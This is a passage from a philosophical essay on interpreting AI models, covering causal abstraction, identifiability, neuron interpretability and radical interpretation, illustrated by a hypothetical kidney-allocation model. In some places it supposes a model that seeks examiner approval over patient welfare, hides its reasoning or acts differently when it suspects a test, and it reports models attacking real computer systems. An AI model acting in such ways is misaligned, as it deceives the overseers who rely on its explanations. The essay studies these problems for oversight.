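James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation answers the argument differently, by rejecting the third step. On this theory, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention that changes *X* would change *Y*. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would still have pecked if the triangle had been crimson, but not if it had been green. The triangle's redness therefore makes the difference to whether the pigeon pecks, even though the triangle could not be red without being some particular shade. Likewise, if every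 activation pattern that carries the same estimate leads to the same recommendation, and patterns that carry the opposite estimate reverse it, then the estimate makes the difference to the recommendation.

Michael Baumgartner pointed out a problem with Woodward's original definition, which required an intervention to change *X* while other causes of *Y* stay fixed. Nobody can change the estimate while the activations stay fixed. Woodward replied that the requirement was only meant for causes that can vary independently, not for what a cause is made of. This seems reasonable, since a drug trial cannot hold every molecule in the blood still and would otherwise be unable to show that lowering blood pressure helps.

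Not every higher-level variable qualifies as a cause under the theory. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines give the example of total cholesterol, which combines a harmful kind with a protective kind. Raising the total by 20 points could make heart disease more or less likely, depending on which kind goes up, so "raising total cholesterol" has no definite effect. A good higher-level variable must have the same effect however the lower level produces it.

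### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes this condition precise. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and colleagues developed it as a method for neural networks. Kästner and Crook consider it particularly promising because it lets researchers test a hypothesis about what a part of a network does by manipulating that part.

Let *L* be the detailed model, here the network, and *H* a simple model with a few named variables. An alignment gives each variable of *H* its own separate group of variables in *L*, and a rule for translating the values of that group into a value of the *H* variable. Write *τ* for all the translation rules together. An intervention *i* sets one or more of these groups to chosen values, and *τ*(*i*) is the matching intervention on *H*. Then *H* is a causal abstraction of *L* if, for every input *x* and every such intervention *i*,

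*τ*(*L*ᵢ(*x*)) = *H*_τ(*i*)(*τ*(*x*)).

We compute the left side by intervening on the network, running it, and translating the result. We compute the right side by translating the input and the intervention, then running the simple model. If the two always agree, the simple model correctly describes what the network does and what it would do if someone changed its internals.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, copy the activations thought to hold a variable, and insert them while the network processes a different input. The simple model predicts the resulting output, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

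Two small programs show why the inner test matters. Both output "permissible" unless an act harms someone without their consent. Program A computes *k*, which is 1 if there is harm without consent, and outputs "permissible" when *k* is 0. Program B computes *n*, which is 1 if there is no harm, and outputs "permissible" when *n* is 1 or there is consent.

| Harm | Consent | *k* in Program A | *n* in Program B | Verdict of both |
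|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | 0 | permissible |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | not permissible |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | permissible |
| no | no | 0 | 1 | permissible |

The programs give the same verdict in all four possible cases, so questioning could not tell them apart. Suppose we run each program on the first case, harm with consent, and copy its stored value into the last case, where there is neither harm nor consent. In Program A, the copied *k* is 0, and the verdict stays "permissible". In Program B, the copied *n* is 0, which represents harm. The input still shows no consent, so the verdict changes to "not permissible".

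There are 16 ways to pair a case that supplies the value with a case that receives it, and the programs give different verdicts in four of them. Someone who mistook Program A for Program B, and took *k* to be *n*, would predict 12 of the 16 results (75%) correctly despite having the mechanism wrong. But their account fails the definition entirely, because *k* is 0 in both the first and the last case while *n* is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so no rule could translate *k* into *n*.

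Two surgeons could differ in the same way as the programs. One might think that a patient's consent means there is nothing to object to, while the other might think that cutting someone open is always a harm, which consent makes acceptable. They would perform the same operations, but we would describe their reasons differently. The test cannot show that *k* or *n* is about harm, because whoever labeled the inputs supplied the word "harm", and that problem belongs to the theory of interpretation.

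The same procedure would help test the life-years explanation of the kidney decision. Researchers could run the model on an altered case in which Patient A has an illness that leaves her few years to gain, copy the activations that supposedly represent the life-years estimate, and insert them into the original case. If the explanation is correct, the model should switch to Patient B, even though the message still describes Patient A as young and healthy. If an association with "young" determined the choice, the inserted estimate should make no difference.

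### When several explanations fit

With the two programs, everyone can see which value to copy. In a neural network, a researcher has to decide where to look and how to translate what is there, and each decision allows more possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the field's usual criteria allow only one explanation of a network's behavior. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions allow only one value for it.

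Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on". The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behavior and then work out what it computes. Méloux and colleagues found that many circuits reproduced the behavior perfectly, and that a single circuit could have many interpretations. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that implements it. When Méloux and colleagues tried this, several incompatible algorithms passed the causal tests, and the same algorithm could pass in several places.

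These networks are tiny, and a large model that handles many tasks at once might allow fewer rival explanations, or more. There is some evidence of the problem in large models too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how different teams mapped the features of the same model and reported different results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, however, argue that a network's implicit explanation is unique. Their standard is stricter, because an account has to match the activations at every layer, and only one sequence of activations actually occurred. But several explanations become possible again once someone translates those activations into words such as "harm" and "consent".

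The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the translation *τ* may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm, which would make causal abstraction trivial. For example, if every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated translation can recover the input from the activations and calculate whatever value the algorithm would have stored. The translation would then be performing the computation attributed to the network.

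They also demonstrated this on untrained language models, whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With a powerful enough translation, the models matched an algorithm for the task with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy.

The usual reply is to insist on simple translations, most often linear ones, which read a variable off a direction in the activations. A linear translation has little capacity to compute the variable itself. It also picks out information the network can readily use, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs. Sutter and colleagues respond that this relies on an assumption about how networks encode information, which causal abstraction does not supply. They are right, but such an assumption can be good science if it makes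 predictions that could fail.

Researchers can get such predictions by using new inputs. For example, they could fit a translation on cases about kidneys and test it on cases about livers or ventilators. If the translation had found an estimate of remaining years, it should keep working, but if it had only learned to recognize the original cases, it would have no basis for interpreting the new ones. Testing it on more kidney cases with the same wording would be much less informative. Researchers can also repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is not evidence that the model contains the higher-level explanation.

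These checks eliminate the absurd explanations, but they may still leave a choice between a very simple explanation that is right 90% of the time and a more complicated one that is right 97% of the time. No theorem determines how much simplicity to give up for seven percentage points of accuracy.

### How far researchers have got

All of this assumes that researchers can find the relevant parts of a large model. Many had stopped looking for them in single neurons, which often respond to seemingly unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) fully explained why this happens in small networks built for the purpose, and superposition became the standard explanation for large models too. It was also a main reason researchers built sparse autoencoders.

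Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes this history. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative directions of each neuron's values) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to neurons that branch out as they learn. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages shift with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing.

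The 2023 figure of 1.7% came from a stricter standard. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that this was the share of GPT-2 neurons (5,203 out of about 307,000) for which a short description captured more than half of the variation in their firing. A neuron can easily have one main function and still fail that test.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and the model's errors in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this a fairly easy test. More impressively, the descriptions could be used to write new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection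 of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Some neurons appear to represent unrelated concepts only because researchers study what activates them and ignore what they contribute to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, it pushes the model toward the word "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

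Other researchers were much less impressed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Potts, one of the developers of causal abstraction, considers the essay little more than a hunch. The article also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

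Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because knowing what a part responds to is much less than knowing how millions of parts produce a decision. Even if researchers knew what every neuron responds to, they would need to intervene on the network to find out which neurons the choice of Patient A depended on.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that this kind of understanding may never come. In their view, years of work had produced little of practical use, and a model that fills terabytes may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to whole concepts. Their position is close to Putnam's view of the peg and directly challenges the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The disagreement is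 partly about labels, though. Kästner and Crook count this top-down approach as a form of mechanistic interpretability, since it also looks for the parts of a network that matter to its behavior.

Leading teams have also lowered their ambitions. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead, and that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific safety problems, and would measure progress on tasks with testable results. A blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a score. It adds that a tool meant to detect a network's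 thoughts by putting its activations into words can describe thoughts the network never had.

That worry is justified. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nothing in the training of Anthropic's translation tool explicitly rewards faithful explanations, so they checked its findings with independent methods. In a test where automated investigators had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those without it.

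Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it riskier to rely on what a model writes. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including by attacking real computer systems. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation drove the decision. The team now tries to answer such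 questions without first explaining the whole mechanism.

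## Radical interpretation: working out beliefs and values from scratch

An intervention can show that some number inside a network controls its choice between two patients, but a person still has to decide that the number stands for years of life. Philosophers have examined the same step in humans by imagining an interpreter who must work out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of it in advance. They call this task radical interpretation. They disagree about how much evidence the interpreter may use and whether any amount of it would single out one answer.

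### Quine's field linguist

The thought experiment began with W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". To test the guess, she points at other rabbits, and then at an owl, and asks "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees for the rabbits and disagrees for the owl.

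This supports the translation of the whole sentence, but not of the word. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit. A second linguist who translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" will hear the same yeses and noes. The first linguist might point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she would first have to translate "the same as", and her rival can translate it as "part of the same animal as".

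Quine thought the facts about meaning consist entirely of observable behavior, so if two translations both fit all of that behavior, there is no fact about which is right, and more evidence would not settle it. Linguists still manage to translate in practice because they assume that the speaker divides up the world roughly as they do.

The kidney case is easier than Quine's in one respect, because youth and remaining years of life can be separated. A young patient with a serious illness may have few years left, whereas rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always appear together.

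### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson adapted the scene in his 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation". According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Davidson was asking what knowledge would let someone understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge. His interpreter observes which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. For instance, she notices that the speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby.

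People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. An interpreter who knew either could work out the other, but she starts with neither. Davidson's solution is again the principle of charity, by which she assumes that the speaker is mostly right about things like the weather and works out meanings on that basis.

Even then, some choices remain open. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". She may mean *green* by the word and have a true belief, or mean *blue* and have a false one. Davidson thinks interpreters may choose either reading, provided they stick to it. He compares this to measuring temperature, which is no less real because we can use either Fahrenheit or Celsius. So he accepts indeterminacy but not Quine's conclusion that there are no facts about meaning.

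The same thing could happen with a moral word. Suppose the model keeps writing that the patient who would gain the most years is the one "in greatest need". It may use "need" to mean *benefit*, or it may have a false belief about who is worse off. The comparison with temperature seems too reassuring here, because the two interpretations differ over whether the model has made a mistake, a kind of difference that never arises between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

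### Lewis's problem: given the physics, solve for the rest

Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) gives the interpreter far more information. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl: the state of each particle, his whole history, and what would have happened in other circumstances. From these facts, the interpreter has to "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences.

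Nobody could actually do this, and Lewis says plainly that he is not asking how anyone could find out about Karl. He is asking how the physical facts *determine* the facts about Karl's mind. The all-knowing interpreter is only a way of dramatizing that question. The answer has to come from constraints that connect attitudes with behavior and evidence, which Lewis thinks are platitudes that everyone already accepts about people. He lists six:

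- Charity: Karl should come out believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: Karl should come out as a party to a convention of truthfulness, under which speakers try to say a sentence only when it is true and expect the same of others.
- Generativity: the meanings of Karl's sentences should follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
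- Manifestation: Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason to deceive.
- The triangle principle: a belief or desire should stay the same whether the interpreter expresses it in Karl's language or in her own.

Charity and rationalization do most of the work. Lewis would spell out rationalization with decision theory. The expected utility of an action *a* is

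EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is how likely the agent thinks each outcome is if it does *a*, and U is how much the agent wants it. Whatever Karl does should have the highest expected utility of the things he could have done, or tie for the highest.

This alone is not enough to identify the model's beliefs and values. Suppose the kidney model expects 20 extra years of life from choosing Patient A and 9 from choosing Patient B. If it wants years of life, choosing Patient A has the higher expected utility. Suppose instead that it wants examiners to approve, and thinks the chance of approval is 0.8 for Patient A and 0.3 for Patient B. Choosing Patient A is again rational.

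The principle of charity is supposed to narrow the range of possible interpretations, and Lewis gives two versions of it. The crude version assigns Karl the interpreter's own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints allow. The better version allows for Karl's history. A single method of learning from experience should produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his, and a single set of basic values should produce roughly our desires given our beliefs and roughly Karl's given his. Lewis says "roughly" because training can change the method and the values too. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to beware of hasty generalizations, or to like raw eel.

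Lewis's main complaint is that Davidson relies too heavily on what people say. Lewis would first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of his behavior and his history of evidence, and only then interpret his language. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, also sees a persistent bias in how Davidson derives his views about the mind from considerations about language. Lewis's order is awkward to apply to a model that only writes text, since nearly everything it does is speech. It suits models that also run software or carry out long tasks, because they leave a record of what they pursued as well as what they wrote.

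Lewis made one large correction in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). The interpreter should find the scheme that works best for Karl's *kind*, and then apply it to Karl. Suppose that in one model of pocket calculator, being in a certain hardware state is having a particular number in register 17. If one calculator of that model is defective, so that the state lacks its usual effects, we would still say that the number is in register 17 when the calculator is in that state.

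A language model's kind is hard to identify. Copies with the same weights are too alike to help. If a company retrains a model for hospital work, a state that used to track years of life might come to respond only to age. We could call that state a defective estimate of years of life if the original model belongs to the same kind, or a normal estimate of age if it doesn't. Lewis concedes that choosing the kind can add further indeterminacy.

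### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) starts with three ways to predict what an object will do. An observer can use physics (the physical stance) or assume the object will work as designed (the design stance), which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. When both are impractical, the observer can treat the object as a rational agent (the intentional stance), attribute to it the beliefs and desires it *ought* to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. People do this without thinking about it when they play against a chess computer.

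Dennett claims that anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in enough detail is a believer in the fullest sense. One worry is that belief then depends on the observer's limitations. Dennett raises it with the example of Martians who are superb physicists, in a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces. The Martians can predict the next stock market closing figures from the movements of particles, without treating the brokers as having beliefs. Dennett answers that they would still miss something real, the patterns in behavior that beliefs and desires pick out.

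These Martians are much like a researcher who understands all of a network's arithmetic but has never asked what the model's goals are. If Dennett is right, the researcher could predict every recommendation without knowing that the model's goal was to save years of life. The pattern would be in the data, though, so the researcher could still go back and find it.

### Computational interpretation

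Chalmers classifies these projects by the evidence they allow. Davidson's is behavioral interpretation, and Lewis's is physical interpretation. AI has made a third kind possible, computational interpretation, in which the interpreter has to work out a system's beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its environment.

A model's radical interpretability is the degree to which someone who starts out knowing none of its beliefs, goals or reasons could work them out from its computation, behavior and surroundings. It differs from mechanistic transparency, because a transparent network could still be hard to interpret if many sets of beliefs and goals fit its mechanism equally well. Interpretation can also succeed only in part, as when an interpreter firmly establishes what a model believes about kidneys but learns nothing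 about what it wants.

Chalmers mentions one limit in principle. No general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so the interpreter might be unable to work out an attitude that depended on such a fact. This seems unlikely to matter for the kidney model, which computes each word in a fixed number of steps.

### Behavior fits too many goals

Karl's desires were only one of several unknowns, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that an interpreter who knew everything an agent would ever do could not work out even its goals. The paper is about machines that learn what humans want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

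They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which scores actions by how well they serve the agent's goals, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The agent's policy *π* is what it would do in every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the agent if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

Every reward function fits every policy. To prove this for any reward function *R* and policy *π*, let *p* be the planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it is given. Testing the agent in more situations does not help, because the proof already assumes that the interpreter knows what the agent would do in all of them.

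If we assume for now that the kidney model always chooses whoever will gain more years, all four pairs below yield its recommendations. The last column shows which of Lewis's constraints counts against each pair.

| Goal | Way of planning | Constraint against it |
|---|---|---|
| Save as many years of life as possible | Choose what serves the goal best | None |
| Save as few years of life as possible | Choose what serves the goal worst | Rationalization |
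| No goal at all | Give a fixed answer to each case | Charity |
| Give exactly the answers it does give | Choose what serves the goal best | Charity |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair, though a natural response, does not select the right one. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The pairs in the last two rows come within a few lines of that minimum, because each is the policy with a small wrapper.

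The pair in the second row comes from reversing both parts of the first. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = *π*.

The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants to save lives from one that wants to waste them but always chooses the action that least serves that goal.

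The remaining step is less secure, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complicated than the silly ones. A reasonable account of a human being has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A language model might be simpler to describe, but even if its true goal and planner made up the shortest description anyone could find, reversing both would lengthen the description by only two minus signs.

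*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the result as a standard drawback of inferring goals from demonstrations. Nobody seriously thinks the kidney model is trying to waste years of life and failing, but the same ambiguity arises in more plausible cases. In the study by Dickerson and colleagues, two models favored the younger patient whatever the patients' health. They may have aimed to save years of life but estimated them badly, or aimed to favor the young and done so competently. Both descriptions fit the same choices, but a hospital would respond to them very differently, because supplying better figures could correct only the bad estimate.

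Suppose the hospital tells the model that the younger patient will gain three years and the older one fifteen, and the model switches to the older patient. Most people would conclude that it wanted to save years all along. I think they would be right, but their conclusion assumes that better information brings an agent's choices closer to its goals. Someone who rejects this assumption could insist that the model wants to favor the young and that the figures distract it.

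### How far internal evidence helps

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside an agent does settle what it believes and wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens, which loses only if Bob has the other two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win big and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens.

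Her call fits both explanations, but her algorithm might fit only one. She wants the money if the algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half. She wants Bob if the algorithm estimates her chance from Bob's behavior and calls when that chance is below one half.

Researchers could use the same approach on a model that always favors the younger patient. They might find that the model's internal estimate of years gained falls sharply when a patient has cancer, but that its choice does not depend on this estimate. That would be strong evidence against the idea that the model values saving years but estimates them badly. If the choice instead depends on an estimate that does not change when a patient has cancer, bad estimation becomes the better explanation.

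However, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading Alice's algorithm works only if variables with names like "Bob's behavior" mean what they seem to mean. A network's activations have no names, so researchers have to name them based on what they respond to and what they affect. This makes the perverse reading possible again. If the network picks the patient with the larger number, someone could say that the number measures how much the model *dislikes* an outcome, and that the model always chooses what it dislikes most.

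This fails because an agent that skillfully brought about what it disliked, in every task and over every time scale, would give us no reason to call the attitude dislike. That is an application of Lewis's rationalization principle; the arithmetic alone does not refute the view. Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar position by starting from the fact that people agree fairly often about what others want. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to Hume's point about "is" and "ought". The comparison is loose, since what an agent wants is arguably a matter of what *is* the case. But their result shows that a complete record of behavior and a preference for simplicity are not enough to work out what an agent wants.

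### Charity about values

Rationalization counts against the perverse planner, but not against a model whose sole goal is to give the answers it gives, because such a model would be perfectly rational. Only charity counts against that reading. We dismiss it because the goal seems pointless to us, which brings the interpreter's own values into the interpretation.

Davidson said openly that he wanted a theory that finds the subject "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own lights. Lewis imagines someone protesting that this is only our opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

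Davidson argues that interpreters have to use charity because disagreement makes sense only against a background of agreement. Two doctors can disagree about who should get a kidney because they agree about what kidneys do, what dying is and why it matters. An interpreter who found her subject wrong about nearly everything would no longer have grounds for thinking that its views were about kidneys at all. *A New Approach to Charity* notes that Davidson also used the principle to dispute the idea that different conceptual schemes could catalogue the same reality in different ways. He did allow for error, since his aim, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, was to make the subject as intelligible as possible, which sometimes means attributing a false belief.

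This is a good defense of charity about beliefs. An agent that was wrong about most things would soon fail at whatever it was trying to do, and a language model like that would predict text badly. Nothing similar keeps an agent's values close to ours. A model could have all of a transplant surgeon's knowledge and have the approval of whoever is reading as its only goal. Its beliefs and its goal would be as intelligible as the surgeon's, though few people would call that goal love of the good.

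So charity is most dangerous where the hospital most needs to be right about the model's values. If the evidence fits both a model that wants to save years of life and one that wants approval, crude charity favors the first because saving years of life is the better goal. An interpreter worried about deception would find that backwards.

Lewis's better version, in which we consider what we would have come to want with the subject's history, gives a different result. The kidney model's history includes a long period in which people rewarded the answers they preferred, and someone with that upbringing might well have learned to seek approval. But this method also relies on the assumption that we share basic values with the subject. Dennett's list of the most basic desires includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, which suits animals but gives very little guidance about a language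 model.

Some philosophers replace charity with a principle of humanity, under which interpreters try to make the subject as intelligible as possible rather than right as often as possible. Byrne mentions this alternative in *Interpretivism* and raises a wider problem about human interpreters. If having beliefs required being interpretable by an idealized human, there could be no believers whose language was beyond human understanding. Davidson accepted that consequence, but it seems to reflect the limits of human understanding more than the limits of what minds there could be.

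### Is a language model a radical case?

Quine's linguist had no dictionary, but the kidney model writes fluent English that it learned from human text. It uses "kidney" to refer to kidneys and "years" to refer to years, so interpreting it might seem no more radical than interpreting a colleague.

This is mostly right about the words a model uses. A model that learned its vocabulary from us has also learned many of our distinctions, so charity about its beliefs is far more justified than it would be for an alien. But a researcher who wants to know what one of the model's internal states represents is in the same position as Quine's linguist, with no dictionary to consult.

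A shared language can also mislead an interpreter. Lewis's truthfulness and manifestation principles let an interpreter read beliefs off speech, but they assume a speaker who takes part in a convention of saying what is true and has no special reason for secrecy. The kidney model learned from millions of passages in which people justify their choices, so it would be likely to produce a sensible justification whether or not that justification described what led to its choice. A model that suspected it was being tested might have the kind of reason for secrecy that Lewis excluded. If we assume that its explanations work like a colleague's, we have assumed what we wanted to find out. It is safer to treat its words as strong evidence of what it can represent but much weaker evidence of what it wants.

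### Interpretivism and realism

On one view, which Byrne calls interpretivism, there are no facts about what a subject believes beyond what an ideal interpreter would say. He defines it roughly as the claim that a subject believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute that belief, and that we can know this equivalence without investigation. He finds it in Davidson and Dennett, but notes a late passage in which Davidson denies having argued that every language must be open to radical interpretation.

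Realists hold that beliefs and desires exist whether or not any interpreter could detect them. Dennett says that realists treat having a belief like having a virus, while the opposing view treats it like having style. He tries to keep something of both views by holding that belief is perfectly objective but that only someone who takes the intentional stance can discern it.

Lewis differs from both Davidson and Dennett here. He holds that the physical facts and the constraints determine the right interpretation, whether or not an interpreter works it out. He admits that when no interpretation satisfies all the constraints perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and then there is no fact about which is right. But if someone proved that two quite different interpretations satisfied all the known constraints perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.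 He calls this a "credo" and gives no argument for it.

Byrne's best objection to interpretivism is that people can have beliefs that an ordinary interpreter could not detect. In his example, you are walking alone when you glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You show no sign of it and forget it before you get home. You certainly believed that there was a rabbit, but an interpreter who watched your every movement would never know. She would need to know what you *would* have said if you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, and ordinary interpreters do not have that kind of knowledge.

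Researchers who study a neural network can often restore its state at a chosen moment, add a question and see how it answers, as many times as they like. They can also examine saved activations afterwards, which matters for another of Byrne's examples, a subject who believes that nobody is observing him and would lose that belief if anyone did. A model might believe that it was dealing with a real hospital and not a test, and recording its activations need not change that belief. Interpretivism is therefore easier to defend for neural networks than for people, provided the interpreter may examine the network's internal states.

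The dispute between interpretivists and realists still matters when experiments don't settle which goal a model has. Suppose researchers have run every experiment they can think of, and "it wants to save years of life but judges illness badly" fits the results as well as "it wants to favor the young but makes an exception for cancer". An interpretivist can say that the model's goal is indeterminate between the two. A realist can say that one of them is true and that nobody knows which, but must then explain what makes it true. If the answer is a fact about the computation or the environment, an interpreter can add it to her evidence. If it is something else, such as whether the model has experiences, studying the mechanism will not reveal it.

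## Reading propositions and reasons from a network

Researchers have the computational facts about a neural network, whereas nobody has ever had the physical facts about a person that Lewis gave Karl's interpreter. Several groups have tried to read propositions, and even reasons, from these computational facts.

A list of active concepts would not be enough, as the example of *kill* and *humans* showed, and even identifying a whole proposition would not tell us the model's attitude toward it. Suppose a bank's model represents that members of some group are often denied loans. The model may believe this or have it as a goal, and the difference would matter a great deal to the bank. It may also just assign the proposition some probability, a degree of belief that philosophers call a credence.

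### What a thought log would record

Chalmers proposes thought logging as the central challenge for this research. A thought-logging system would use the computational facts about a model, and perhaps some facts about its surroundings, to list the model's attitudes over time. In his short example, the log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

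He suggests two additions. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial part in forming it, and mechanism logging would name the internal parts responsible. An invented log for the kidney case could combine all of these:

| Entry | Attitude | Content | Reasons | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judgment, credence 0.9 | Patient A would gain about 20 years | Hospital's message | Neuron group P |
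| 2 | Judgment, credence 0.8 | Patient B would gain about 9 years | Hospital's message | Neuron group P |
| 3 | Goal | The kidney saves as many years of life as possible | None | Neuron group Q |
| 4 | Judgment, credence 0.9 | Giving the kidney to Patient A saves more years | Entries 1 and 2 | Neuron group R |
| 5 | Goal | I recommend Patient A | Entries 3 and 4 | Neuron group S |

The hospital would mostly care about the fourth column, which traces the recommendation to years of life and includes neither the word "young" nor the approval of examiners. Entry 3 has no reasons because the model did not derive that goal from any other attitude. Training presumably caused the model to have the goal, but it is not the model's reason for having it.

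*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, applies the problem of indeterminacy to logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes fit equally well, there is no unique log to find. For example, someone could make the reader's approval the goal in entry 3 and adjust the judgments to match. Researchers could test that log by telling the model that the reader favors Patient B, but the objection becomes serious if no experiment distinguishes between the competing logs. The abstract concludes that we must then either reject interpretivism or defend stricter constraints.

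### What makes a state about something

To fill in the third column, researchers need to explain why an internal state is about one thing and not another. Chalmers says that most philosophical theories of this use one or both of two principles.

According to the information principle, what a state represents depends on what causes it. The state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, so a neuron that fires when an edge appears at a certain angle represents edges at that angle. Theories differ on whether the relevant conditions are the system's present surroundings or those in which evolution or training shaped it.

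Under the use principle, what a state causes is evidence of what it represents. If amplifying a pattern of activations makes a model talk about cats or look for them, that is evidence that the pattern represents cats. The version for desire is that, roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

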